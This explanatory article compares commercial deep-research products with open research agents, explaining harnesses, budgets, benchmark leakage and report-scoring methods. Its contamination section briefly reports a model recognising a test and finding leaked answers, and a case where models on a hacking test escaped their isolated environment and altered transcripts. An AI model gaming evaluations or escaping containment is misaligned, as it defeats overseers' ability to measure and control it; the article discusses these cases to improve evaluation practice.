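# Comparing autonomous research systems with commercial deep-research products

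## What is being compared?

A deep-research product is a hosted commercial service that searches the web for minutes or longer and returns a report with citations. Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Anthropic each run one. An autonomous research system is any AI system that carries out a research task over many steps without human direction, whether it writes reports or runs experiments. Companies, universities and non-profit institutes have released many such systems since 2024, and developers often say their new system beats the commercial products.

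By these definitions, the commercial products are also autonomous research systems. They differ from the others mostly in how people access them. A customer sends a question to the vendor's servers and receives a report, while the vendor keeps the system's workings private. The systems that developers compare with these products, the challengers, range from free downloads that do the same job to systems that do a rather different job.

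### From prompt to cited report

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes the steps a customer sees. The customer describes the result they want, and can attach files or name websites to search. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions. It then drafts a research plan, which the customer can edit before the search starts. During the search, the customer can watch its progress, interrupt it, narrow the question or change which sources ChatGPT may use. The finished report includes citations or links, a list of sources and a history of the research process.

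The software runs a loop between the plan and the report. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program has to do the searching. Yu (2026) describes the steps in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, a survey of the field. The program sends the question to the model. If the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and calls the model again. It repeats this until it reaches a stopping condition, then gives the user the answer. Because each search result becomes part of the input for the next step, a page found early can change the direction of the rest of the run.

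At launch, OpenAI said its deep-research product would take 5 to 30 minutes per report. According to Google's developer page, the *Gemini Deep Research agent* finishes most tasks in under 20 minutes and has a 60-minute limit, while an ordinary Gemini model answers in seconds.

### The main products

Google came first, with Gemini Deep Research on 11 December 2024. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 and Perplexity on 14 February, both with "deep research" in the name. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the three did "effectively the same thing", which was to gather material from many websites and use a model that can take in a lot of text at once to turn it into a report. United Nations University also lists xAI's Grok 3, released on 17 February. Anthropic released its version, called Research, on 15 April, initially as an early beta on three plans and in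 three countries (*Claude takes research to new places*, 2025).

By late 2026 the four main products stood as follows.

- OpenAI's product ran on the models o3 and o4-mini until February 2026, when the company switched it to GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*. The help page now promises "the latest models" without naming them, and lets customers pick an older one.
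- Google has offered developers two agents since April 2026. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, introduced both as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Research favours speed. Deep Research Max spends more computation on searching and on refining the report. The same infrastructure serves the Gemini app.
- Perplexity moved Deep Research into Computer, its general-purpose agent, in June 2026. Computer sends parts of a research task to more than 20 different models, as MarkTechPost's *Perplexity Moves Deep Research Into Computer* (2026) reported.
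- Anthropic includes Research in every paid Claude plan, according to Anthropic's *Use research on Claude*. It draws on the same usage allowance as ordinary conversation and can exhaust it faster.

### Two kinds of challenger

Some challengers write reports or answer research questions using the web, as the products do. Tongyi DeepResearch comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and LongCat from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. LangChain's Open Deep Research is free software that users can run with a language model of their choice.

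DR Tulu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and three universities, shows how small such a system can be. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, started from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Live web searches are slow and cost money, so during training the model searched pages the team had collected in advance, which cut the cost of searching 260-fold. Across ten benchmarks the finished system averaged 49.3, against 39.6 for the strongest earlier open agent, and came within 0.9 points of a general model nearly 100 times its size. The team has released the model, the code and the training environments, so anyone can examine how the system works. The paper's main claim is a lead over other open agents, not over the products of OpenAI or Google.

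General-purpose coding agents, which are command-line tools for programmers that can also search and read the web, now also compete with deep-research products. In *AI Deep Research*, a test from September 2026, Kalelioğlu gave the same 20 business research briefs to four coding agents and to Exa Agent, a purpose-built research service. Three of the coding agents scored higher than Exa Agent. Two of those three, Codex CLI and Claude Code, come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a vendor's deep-research product can compete with its own coding agent. The test did not include the deep-research features of ChatGPT or Claude.

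The other kind of challenger is the AI scientist system, which forms hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, and writes up the results. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and FARS both work on machine-learning problems, where an experiment is a program that the system can write and run. Kosmos analyses datasets that scientists supply and reads related literature. These systems may produce a paper with new data, and a cited summary of existing pages is at most one step in that process. People also judge them in other ways, including peer review of their papers.

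The boundary is less firm in the literature. Yu points out that "deep research" is a recent term with no agreed definition, and the survey's own definition covers both kinds of system. It separates them by emphasis, with deep research in industry leaning towards better engines for processing information. More usefully here, it also sorts research by whether the work happens on the internet, in a simulation or in a physical experiment. A report-writing system stays on the internet and an AI scientist system goes beyond it, so the developers of both could say they beat "deep research" even though they had set their systems different tasks.

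### The parts of a system

Every system of either kind has a base model, which is the language model without any research workflow added. The harness is the software around the base model that handles planning, search tools, memory, division of labour and editing. A system that writes reports also needs a search engine to supply the pages. Each system also has a budget, which limits the searches, computing, time or money it may use on one task.

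Perplexity's product shows the division clearly because its parts come from different firms. *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the product ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Perplexity's competitor Anthropic, together with Perplexity's own search engine. The harness was also Perplexity's, and the company promised that every advanced query would use that model and "the same agentic harness and toolkit", according to The Tech Outlook. The arrangement was already changing that month. Fortune (2026) described the new Computer agent as using 19 models, with Google's Gemini assigned to deep research and Claude to coordination. A score for "Perplexity" from early 2026 therefore partly measures Anthropic's model, and a later score may reflect many models.

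Harnesses differ considerably even when the base model is the same. A simple one runs a single loop like the one Yu describes. Anthropic's Research divides the work among several agents, meaning language models that use tools in a loop. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, a lead agent analyses the question, chooses a strategy and starts several subordinate agents that search in parallel, while another agent handles citations. Each subordinate agent works with its own stock of text. According to the passage Willison quotes from Anthropic's account, this is meant to compress the information, as the subordinate agents explore different sides of the question and pass only the most important material back to the lead agent.

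The search engine determines which pages the model can see, and it can also affect how the model behaves. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that a model trained with a weaker search tool searched more persistently and then did better on the live web than one trained with a stronger tool.

Budgets vary widely. Google estimates that a typical Deep Research task takes about 80 searches and 250,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and costs $1 to $3. Deep Research Max may use up to 160 searches and 900,000 tokens, at a cost of $3 to $7. Anthropic's engineers say an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many, as reported in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs*.

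A larger budget can raise a system's score without a change of model. When OpenAI tested its system on GAIA, a set of real-world questions with known answers, the system averaged 67.36% with one attempt per question and scored 72.57% using the consensus of 64 attempts. Budget also matters when interpreting Exa Agent's result. Exa Agent cost $1.00 per task and took a median of 5.5 minutes, while Codex CLI, which came top, cost $13.38 at list prices and took about 42 minutes.

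Most published comparisons are system-level, meaning they compare whole products as delivered. Buyers need this kind of comparison because they get the whole product, but it does not isolate the effect of the model, harness, search engine or budget.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them. Its tasks may be public, partly hidden or entirely private. A baseline is a system or score that a new system is compared against. The baselines for DR Tulu 2 include Tongyi DeepResearch.

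Some tasks can be scored by matching a single right answer, but a long report has no single right version, so testers score it against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that are often weighted. Kalelioğlu's rubrics had 42 to 74 pass-or-fail checks per brief. One check might require a cost table to include a unit price and its source. Checking a hundred reports by hand would take very long, so testers usually use a judge, a language model that grades another system's output. Kalelioğlu used two judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and a third model to settle their disagreements.

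A trajectory is the record of a run's queries, opened pages, intermediate reasoning and actions. Two systems can produce equally good reports through very different trajectories, one by careful reading and the other by luck. Challengers with open code can publish their full trajectories. Customers of the commercial products generally see less. For example, ChatGPT shows an activity history, and Google's agent supplies reasoning summaries only on request.

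### What "better" can mean

"Our system is better" can stand for at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim from a comparison is that one configuration scored higher than another on a particular test. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported that the model behind its product answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, against 9.1% for its earlier model o1. According to a footnote, deep research had web browsing and a programming tool, and the table lists neither for any other model. The result supports a claim about scores, but it doesn't show how much of the gap o1 would have closed with the same tools.

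A developer may instead mean that the system's design, such as how it plans, divides the work or trains the model, causes the improvement and would help other people's systems too. To support that claim, the developer has to change the design and keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did this for one part of their design. They kept the training questions fixed and changed only the stored pages, and pages gathered for those questions gave better results than a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. Their ten-point lead over the strongest earlier open agent alone could not have shown this, because rival agents differ in more than their stored pages.

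The most ambitious claim is that the system does better research. OpenAI's launch announcement came close to this when it promised reports "at the level of a research analyst". For this claim, a score matters only as evidence of whether the findings are correct and worth having, and it can mislead. Codex CLI scored 0.79 out of 1 on Kalelioğlu's rubrics, the best of the five tools, but its reports fully reproduced only 198 of the 434 facts that the briefs called for. Claude Code scored slightly lower on the rubrics but reproduced slightly more of the facts. The test also did not establish whether the cited pages supported the statements attached to them, which a reader relying on the reports would want to know.

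### Who makes the comparisons

Challengers usually publish a comparison along with their system, as Chen and colleagues did. Vendors do the same for their products. Perplexity released its own benchmark in February 2026, and *DRACO* (2026) reports that Perplexity Deep Research came first in every subject area and rubric category, ahead of entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Academic groups build benchmarks and run other people's systems on them, though some, like the universities behind DR Tulu 2, are also challengers. Outside testers such as Kalelioğlu, a researcher at the firm AIMultiple, write mainly for people choosing a tool.

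## What do tests with a known answer show when the system can search the web?

The simplest way to compare two research systems is to give both the same questions and count the right answers. Each question has a short answer, such as a name, a number or a list, that the test's designers already know. Grading is easy and requires little judgement, so vendors and challengers both rely on these tests. One challenger is Tencent's Yunque DeepResearch, an open-source system in which a main agent hands subtasks to specialised ones. In *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report*, Cai, Lai and colleagues (2026) base their claim that the system achieves state-of-the-art performance on such tests. However, the answers may also be on the web, where the system can find them.

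### Four common tests

- GAIA's real-world questions call for browsing and other tools.
- Humanity's Last Exam now has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, some of them with images. Testers run it both with and without web access.
- BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers a system must piece together from many web pages.
- DeepSearchQA has 900 prompts in 17 fields, and asks for a complete list of answers.

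Here is an invented question in the style of BrowseComp: "Which novel, published between 1950 and 1970 by a former ship's doctor, had a Finnish translator who later sat in parliament?" No single page is likely to answer this, so the system has to gather candidates that fit one clue and test them against the others. Anyone can check the title it finds in a few minutes, though.

DeepSearchQA's answers are lists, which can be partly right, so it uses a different score, F1. F1 combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the system listed). Padding a list with wrong guesses lowers precision. If there are ten correct items and a system lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 80%.

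The best systems now score above 90% on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model 91.5% on BrowseComp, against 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A table from R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. On DeepSearchQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an F1 of 92.5% in February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIA as largely saturated, meaning that leading systems score too close to the top for the test to separate them. BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA are close to that point. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp by only about nine questions.

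Humanity's Last Exam appears to leave more room for improvement. The best score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%, for Claude Fable 5.1 with tools, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%. But Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 64.7%, and faults in the test may explain some of the remaining gap. Auditors removed some of its biology and chemistry questions as wrong, ambiguous or in conflict with the literature. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

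The exam is also a weaker test of search than it used to be. Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, so most of its score came from what the model could already do. In 2025 search made a much larger relative difference, lifting xAI's Grok 4 from 25.4% to 38.6%. BrowseComp is therefore the better test of searching. All of these recent scores are for models that a vendor ran with search tools attached, not for the deep-research products that customers would use.

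### What a correct short answer shows

A correct answer to a BrowseComp question is decent evidence that a system can find scattered facts and combine them, since a guess is unlikely to be right. It is weaker evidence that the system would write a good report. Someone who orders a report wants it to cover the subject, weigh sources that disagree and cite pages that support its statements. A short-answer test gives full marks to a correct answer even if its source is bad or missing. DeepSearchQA tests coverage to some extent, because missing items lower the score, but the items are still facts that somebody settled in advance.

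The test that Xie and colleagues built shows part of what is missing. Each of its 100 tasks is a table with eight entities, such as carmakers, as rows and eight quantities as columns. Only one column requires a figure that a company has disclosed. For the others, the system must calculate a figure from several sources, project it under a stated scenario, or recognise that no authoritative source gives it. Where a figure is unavailable, any precise number scores zero. The best of nine configurations, GPT-5.5 running in Codex CLI, scored 33.37%. The same model scored 84.4% on BrowseComp. The two tests used different search tools and budgets, but a gap this large suggests that success at finding facts does not easily carry over to working with them.

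Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is no longer the bottleneck, because it accounts for only 12–14% of errors. That conclusion may be too strong, because most cells in the tables require calculation or judgement, so most errors would be of those kinds anyway. The best configuration also scored only slightly higher on the column of disclosed figures (37.84%) than overall.

### How answers leak during a search

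Search-time contamination occurs when a system being tested finds the question, its source or its answer on the web. Researchers usually publish benchmarks so that others can repeat their results, and people then copy the questions to forums, study sites and dataset collections. A system that searches for a phrase from the question can find one of these copies.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often three Perplexity agents, one of them its deep-research model, found test material online while answering questions. They used Humanity's Last Exam and two older tests, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, with the test's name in its address. For each agent,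 they flagged about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with around 1% on SimpleQA and 2–4% on GPQA. In one log, the agent had worked out its own answer, then found the official one and switched to it.

The agents did better on the flagged questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, but those questions might have been easier. So the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is good evidence that the leaks helped, because it compares the same questions with and without the leak. The effect on the whole score was small. If the fall is in percentage points, 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total by about half a point.

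The true effect could be larger, because the check covered only one website. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted searches. Copies and discussions of the tests posted after their release may explain the difference. But newer pages can also contain legitimate evidence, and the date filter relied on incomplete information about when pages appeared.

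A leak that reaches every product equally may not change their ranking, but this one apparently reached Perplexity's agents far more often than the others. Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The team suspected that those agents' tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### Three types of leak

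A Hugging Face URL does not prove that the page contained the answer, and answers also leak from many other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore divided leaks into three types and built a detector for each in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*.

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include an address that points to the benchmark or to exam material. The team looked for address patterns such as dataset names and study sites like Quizlet.
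- Question-context leakage: a page contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer. The team measured the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length.
- Explicit answer leakage: a page contains both the question and its answer. A judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made this decision under strict instructions. It had to find long verbatim passages of the question with the correct answer attached, so a similar question or a helpful medical guideline did not count.

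The first detector can raise false alarms because its patterns include common words like "test" and "question". A web address about blood tests could set it off. The third detector, the judge, is much better. Human annotators checked 160 questions from one benchmark and confirmed every leak the judge had flagged. The judge had caught 83% of the leaks they found.

The main experiment used Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open system, because it exposes its full trajectories. The team, which includes members of the Alibaba lab that developed it, ran the system on six medical tests with 6,803 questions in total. Two of these are MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, and HLE-149, the audited set of biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In the results table, "No benchmark address" refers to the questions for which the first detector found nothing.

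| Test | Questions | Answer exposed | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, no benchmark address | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 91.28% | 92.78% | −1.5 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 94.86% | 94.24% | +0.6 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 87.34% | 90.24% | −2.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 40.61% | 37.64% | +3.0 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 24.83% | 20.78% | +4.1 |
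| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 76.17% | 74.38% | +1.8 |

Once the system had opened a page with the answer, it usually got the question right. It correctly answered 33 of 34 such questions on MedQA, about 95% on MedMCQA and all three on HLE-149, but only 17 of 23 on MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say accuracy is over 95% however hard the test. Some websites list the answer options in a different order, which can mislead the system for a turn or two.

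The trajectories show this happening within individual questions. On MedQA, the system's provisional answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% just after. On MedXpertQA, the figure rose from 8% to 48%. These increases are somewhat exaggerated because turns without a provisional answer counted as wrong. Still, the comparison uses the same questions before and after, so it does not require two groups of questions to be equally hard.

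### Were the questions equally difficult?

The study's main estimate, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, depends on Wang and colleagues' assumption that questions with and without a leak are about equally difficult. If they are, any gap in accuracy comes mainly from the leak. The 4% appears to be the HLE-149 figure in the last column, which is the overall score minus the score on questions with no benchmark address.

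The counts in the table do not support that reading. The system saw a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have missed all three without those answers, they added only two points, so the other two points must have another cause. MedXpertQA is a clearer case, because leaked answers on 0.9% of questions cannot raise a score by three points.

The MedMCQA results suggest the same thing. The system found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions, far more than on any other test, but the same subtraction gives a negative number. This is more likely because the two groups contain different questions than because leaks made the system worse. Harder questions tend to take more searches, and each search is another chance for a benchmark address to turn up. Other features of a question, such as its subject or how widely people have copied it, could shift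 the difference in the opposite direction.

A more useful estimate multiplies the share of questions whose answer the system saw by the gain in accuracy from the leak on those questions. For HLE-149 this gives roughly 1.5 points, if the system would otherwise have got about a quarter of the three questions right. For MedMCQA it gives about 2.5 points if the exposed questions were as hard as the others, but they may have been harder, which would make this figure too low. Nobody reran the exposed questions with the leaking pages blocked, the method Han and colleagues used, so the gain remains a guess.

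### Exposure and inflation

Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, and compared the pages it had visited with the questions, checking the matches by hand. For 60 of the questions, Gemini had opened a page that contained both the question and the correct answer.

Leaked answers explain little of Gemini's accuracy, which was 99% with search and 97% without. Without search it got three questions wrong in total, so it answered at least 57 of the 60 exposed questions correctly with no web page to copy from. The leaks can have added only two or three correct answers, and a difference of two questions could also be chance.

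Exposure is how often a system comes across the answer, and inflation is how much this raises its score. A lot of exposure can cause almost no inflation on an easy test but would cause a lot on a hard one. For example, suppose a system could answer 25% of the questions unaided and copied correctly whenever it saw an answer. If it came across 60% of the answers, its score would rise to 70%.

Turning off search does not rule out leaked answers, because Gemini may have learned the MedQA questions in training. The test dates from 2020, and exam-preparation sites have copied it widely. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models that could reproduce whole test questions, along with reference answers that were nowhere in the input. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking.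 Many challengers build on public base models, and Qin and colleagues warn against assuming that these are free of leaked test material.

Products also differed in how often they opened pages containing the answer. On the same 100 questions, Step Deep Research did so for nine and Valyu Deep Research for none. Valyu seems to search curated sources, such as the medical database PubMed, instead of the open web. Wang and colleagues then tested it on 100 PubMedQA questions, which come from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks for most of them (the paper gives both 65 and 78).

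It is debatable whether the PubMedQA result counts as contamination, because a research system ought to find the study that answers a medical question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sensibly treats access to an answer as contamination when it lets a system reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. By that rule, opening the original abstract would be fair on a test of literature search but a shortcut on a test of medical reasoning, while copying from a published answer key would be a shortcut on both.

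### When a model recognises the test

A system can find a leaked answer by accident, but a model that recognises the test could also search for one deliberately. Anthropic dealt with a case of this general kind in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after an improved check for cheating flagged what the company called "unintended solutions". The correction links to a separate account of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is taking a test) on BrowseComp.

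For the multi-agent version, the check flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked answers and reran those questions. Claude still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%. Anthropic did apply this stricter rule to the single-agent version, marking all three flagged questions wrong without rerunning them.

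Rerunning the flagged questions gives a better estimate of score inflation than marking them all wrong, because the system still gets credit for those it can answer legitimately. Marking them all wrong is simpler and errs toward a low score. Either way, the correction was a fraction of a point, but the leaders on BrowseComp are now so close that even this could matter. The check flagged more questions than the roughly nine that separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5.

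### Remedies

Blocking websites takes little effort, and rerunning a test with sites blocked directly measures how much leaked answers inflate the score. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites and then had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of a leaked answer. Staff reviewed the flagged cases and marked the confirmed ones wrong. Transcripts need checking because no blocklist is complete. After the scores were first released, a better check found three more cases, which lowered the result from 53.1% to 53.0%. Outside testers may not be able to block any sites. Han and colleagues ran their main experiments on Perplexity's agents partly because the other vendors offered few controls over sources.

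Some benchmark designers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Others try to keep questions off the open web by requiring people to request access. But Han and colleagues found that third parties had uploaded copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA without either protection, in some cases after removing the canary string.

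**Private questions** go further, since nobody can copy a question they have never seen. But Angulo and colleagues, who sort leaks into five types by the remedy each one defeats, argue that a private test set stops only the first type, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. A model may still have trained on the documents behind the questions, on later reports of an outcome it has to predict, or on many questions with the same pattern. In the fifth type, the system gets the answer during the test. A private set no longer protects against this once someone puts the questions online, and a tester who submits them to a hosted product also shows them to the vendor.

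Newly written questions reduce the risk for a while. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended, and compares them with questions about older facts. This helps against leaks through training data, but a system with live search may find the answers once the questions or answer key appear on the web, which could be the day the benchmark comes out. New questions also make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. Using a frozen corpus avoids the live web, but it means testing the system without its usual search engine.

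**Published trajectories** let other people find leaks but do not prevent them. Angulo and colleagues argue that this check has to cover each run, because a benchmark's designers cannot know what a particular system will retrieve. They audited score reports and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five types of leak, though their coders often disagreed with one another. Han and colleagues point out that a published log can spread the test questions further. Transcripts can also be unreliable. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment, and investigators later found that the transcripts had been altered. For ordinary web searches the transcript remains the best record available, and a comparison is fairer if the tester checks both systems' transcripts by the same rule. Otherwise a developer who looks for leaks and deducts points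 for them could score lower than one who never looked.

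## How are long research reports scored?

Testers can score a long report without an answer key by comparing it with a reference report, checking it against a rubric, or checking whether its sources support its statements. Developers often publish several such scores together. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan, 2026) reports 55.25 on DeepResearch Bench, 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II and 79.83 on ResearchRubrics. LongCat scored higher on all three than the deep-research products of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The three scores have quite different meanings, although each looks like a mark out of 100.

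### Comparison with a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks that experts wrote in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Its mix of subjects matches that of about 44,000 research requests that people had sent to a chatbot with web search.

In early trials, a judge that read one report at a time tended to give every report a high score, which hid real differences. The scoring procedure, called RACE, therefore has the judge read each report alongside a reference report on the same task.

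1. The judge decides how much four dimensions matter for the task: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. In a sample task about investing in suburban charging stations for electric cars, the weights are 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.
2. The judge writes weighted criteria for each dimension. For a report on remote work and commercial property, one criterion is whether it covers offices, shops and industrial buildings.
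3. A language model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can distort the judge's marks.
4. The judge gives both reports a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted average is each report's overall mark.
5. A formula combines the two marks:

score = 100 × target ÷ (target + reference)

If the new report earns 8.0 and the reference earns 7.5, the score is 100 × 8.0 ÷ (8.0 + 7.5), or 51.6. A score of 50 therefore means the new report matched the reference, not that it earned half the available marks. A report with twice the reference's mark scores only 66.7. If the reference earns 7.5, a new report with a perfect 10 scores 57.1.

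The formula gives good reports scores within a narrow range. LongCat's score of 55.25 means its marks were roughly 23% higher than those of the reference reports. It beat the best of the three products by 0.30 points, which is about 0.1 marks on a ten-point scale if the reference reports averaged 7.5.

The references are reports written by the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research. Gemini's product scored 48.88 when Du and colleagues tested it that month, about what one would expect when it is compared with its own reports. OpenAI's scored 46.98 and Perplexity's 42.25. Meituan used the official references unchanged in September 2026, so a score above 50 now shows an improvement on a product from seventeen months earlier. Experts wrote only the tasks, although *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mistakenly calls the references "expert reference reports".

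Critics of *DeepResearch Bench* call its original set-up circular because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, powered the product that wrote the reference reports, and did the marking. GPT-5.5 has been the official judge since May 2026. A mediocre reference is not necessarily a problem, since every system is compared with the same one. A more serious limitation is that the judge receives only the task, the criteria, the report being scored and the reference, with no citations or web access, so a fluent report with invented figures could score well.

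### Scoring with a rubric

With a rubric, the main question is where the criteria come from.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from articles written by experts. A language model extracted candidate criteria from each article, and people spent more than 400 hours checking and revising them. This produced 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for 132 tasks, about 71 per task. The benchmark groups them under information recall (whether the system found the right evidence), analysis and presentation. LongCat's score of 51.35 therefore means that its reports met roughly half the criteria. In January 2026, even the best systems met fewer than half. The top score on Mercor's leaderboard for the benchmark, which uses 130 of the tasks, is 56.1%.

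To prevent search-time contamination, the rules forbid systems from consulting the source articles. Because the scoring criteria are fixed in advance from each article, a system that finds an important study the experts missed gets no credit for it, and a report that corrects an error in the article could lose a mark.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write the criteria from scratch, 2,593 of them for 101 prompts. Three people worked on each prompt in turn. The paper calls them experts, by which it means people with a strong science or engineering background who chose familiar topics, not specialists in each subject. The prompts include everyday requests such as consumer research and business planning. (*DRACO*, the benchmark that Perplexity built from requests to its own product, also uses expert rubrics.)

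Each criterion in ResearchRubrics has a weight between −5 and +5. Negative weights are penalties for faults such as factual errors, irrelevant material or wordiness. To get the score, the tester adds up the weights of the criteria that apply to the report and divides by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a fourth that penalizes a fault with a weight of −4. A report that meets the first two criteria, misses the third and commits the fault scores (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 10, or 40%. Without the fault, it would have scored 80%. The divisor is the sum of the positive weights because the best possible report avoids the penalty. A report that met none of the positive criteria and committed the fault would score −40%. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which also uses these rubrics, confirms that scores can fall below zero.

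The judge can also give half credit, which complicates comparisons. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this in the ICLR 2026 conference version of their paper with a report on whether social media has been good for society. The report can earn 5 points for covering at least five areas of society and 3 for discussing laws or regulation, and it can lose 4 for sweeping claims without citations, especially about mental health. It meets the first criterion, misses the second and is partly at fault for uncited claims. With half credit, it loses 2 points and scores (5 − 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%. Under strict yes-or-no marking, a partial fault counts as no fault, so the score rises to 62.5%.

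Half credit usually raises a system's score over a whole test. Gemini's score rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, OpenAI's from 59.7% to 66.4% and Perplexity's from 48.7% to 56.6%. Researchers do not all use the same version of the scoring, and *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses yes-or-no marking. A developer that gave its own system half credit and compared the result with a product's yes-or-no score could gain six to eight points without its system writing a better report.

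Longer reports also tend to score higher, since they have more chances to meet a criterion. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score for Gemini and OpenAI (about 0.24 to 0.28). They think the correlation mostly reflects extra content rather than padding, but say they cannot rule out a bias towards length. Testing for that bias would require varying the length of reports while keeping their content the same.

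### Checking the citations

A report can satisfy a rubric and still cite pages that do not support it, so testers often check citations separately. Two common measures are **citation precision**, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, and **citation recall**, the share of statements needing a source that have a citation to one that supports them. If a report makes 50 claims that need a source and has only three citations, each supporting a different claim, its precision is 100% and its recall is 6%.

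The second procedure in DeepResearch Bench, FACT, measures precision, called "citation accuracy". A judge lists each statement in the report with the web address cited for it, and merges duplicates that take the same fact from the same page. A program then fetches the text of each page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. If a report has 40 distinct statement-address pairs and the pages support 32 of them, its citation accuracy is 80% and it has 32 "effective citations". A report with no citations gets zero for accuracy.

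On this test, Perplexity's product had the highest citation accuracy, 90.2%, with about 31 effective citations per report. Gemini's had 81.4% accuracy and 111 effective citations, and OpenAI's had 78.0% and 41. A reader who wants to trust each citation might choose Perplexity, and one who wants many leads to follow might choose Gemini. Neither measure shows recall, because both ignore statements without a citation.

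*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares every statement in a report with every source the report lists, whether or not the statement cites it. It records the results in two grids, each with a row per statement and a column per source. One grid shows which sources each statement cites, and the other shows which sources support it.

In a worked example from Venkit and colleagues, an answer contains seven citations, four of which point to a source that supports the statement. Citation accuracy is therefore 4/7, or 57%. The support grid has ten ticks, each marking a place where a citation would have been correct, and the answer used four of them. This gives a score of 4/10, or 40%, on what they call citation thoroughness. This is a demanding kind of recall because a statement with three supporting sources has to cite all three to get full marks. They also report the share of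 relevant statements that no listed source supports, which is one in six in the example.

DeepTRACE tested the products on 303 questions in August 2025. OpenAI's had the highest citation accuracy at 79.1%, followed by Perplexity's at 58.0% and Gemini's at 50.3% (the paper's text gives 40.3%). FACT, which also measured precision, had ranked Perplexity first and OpenAI last of the three. The tests were four months apart, so the products may have changed, and the questions and judges also differed. More than half of the DeepTRACE questions were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. A claim that one product cites more accurately than another therefore needs to specify the test and its date.

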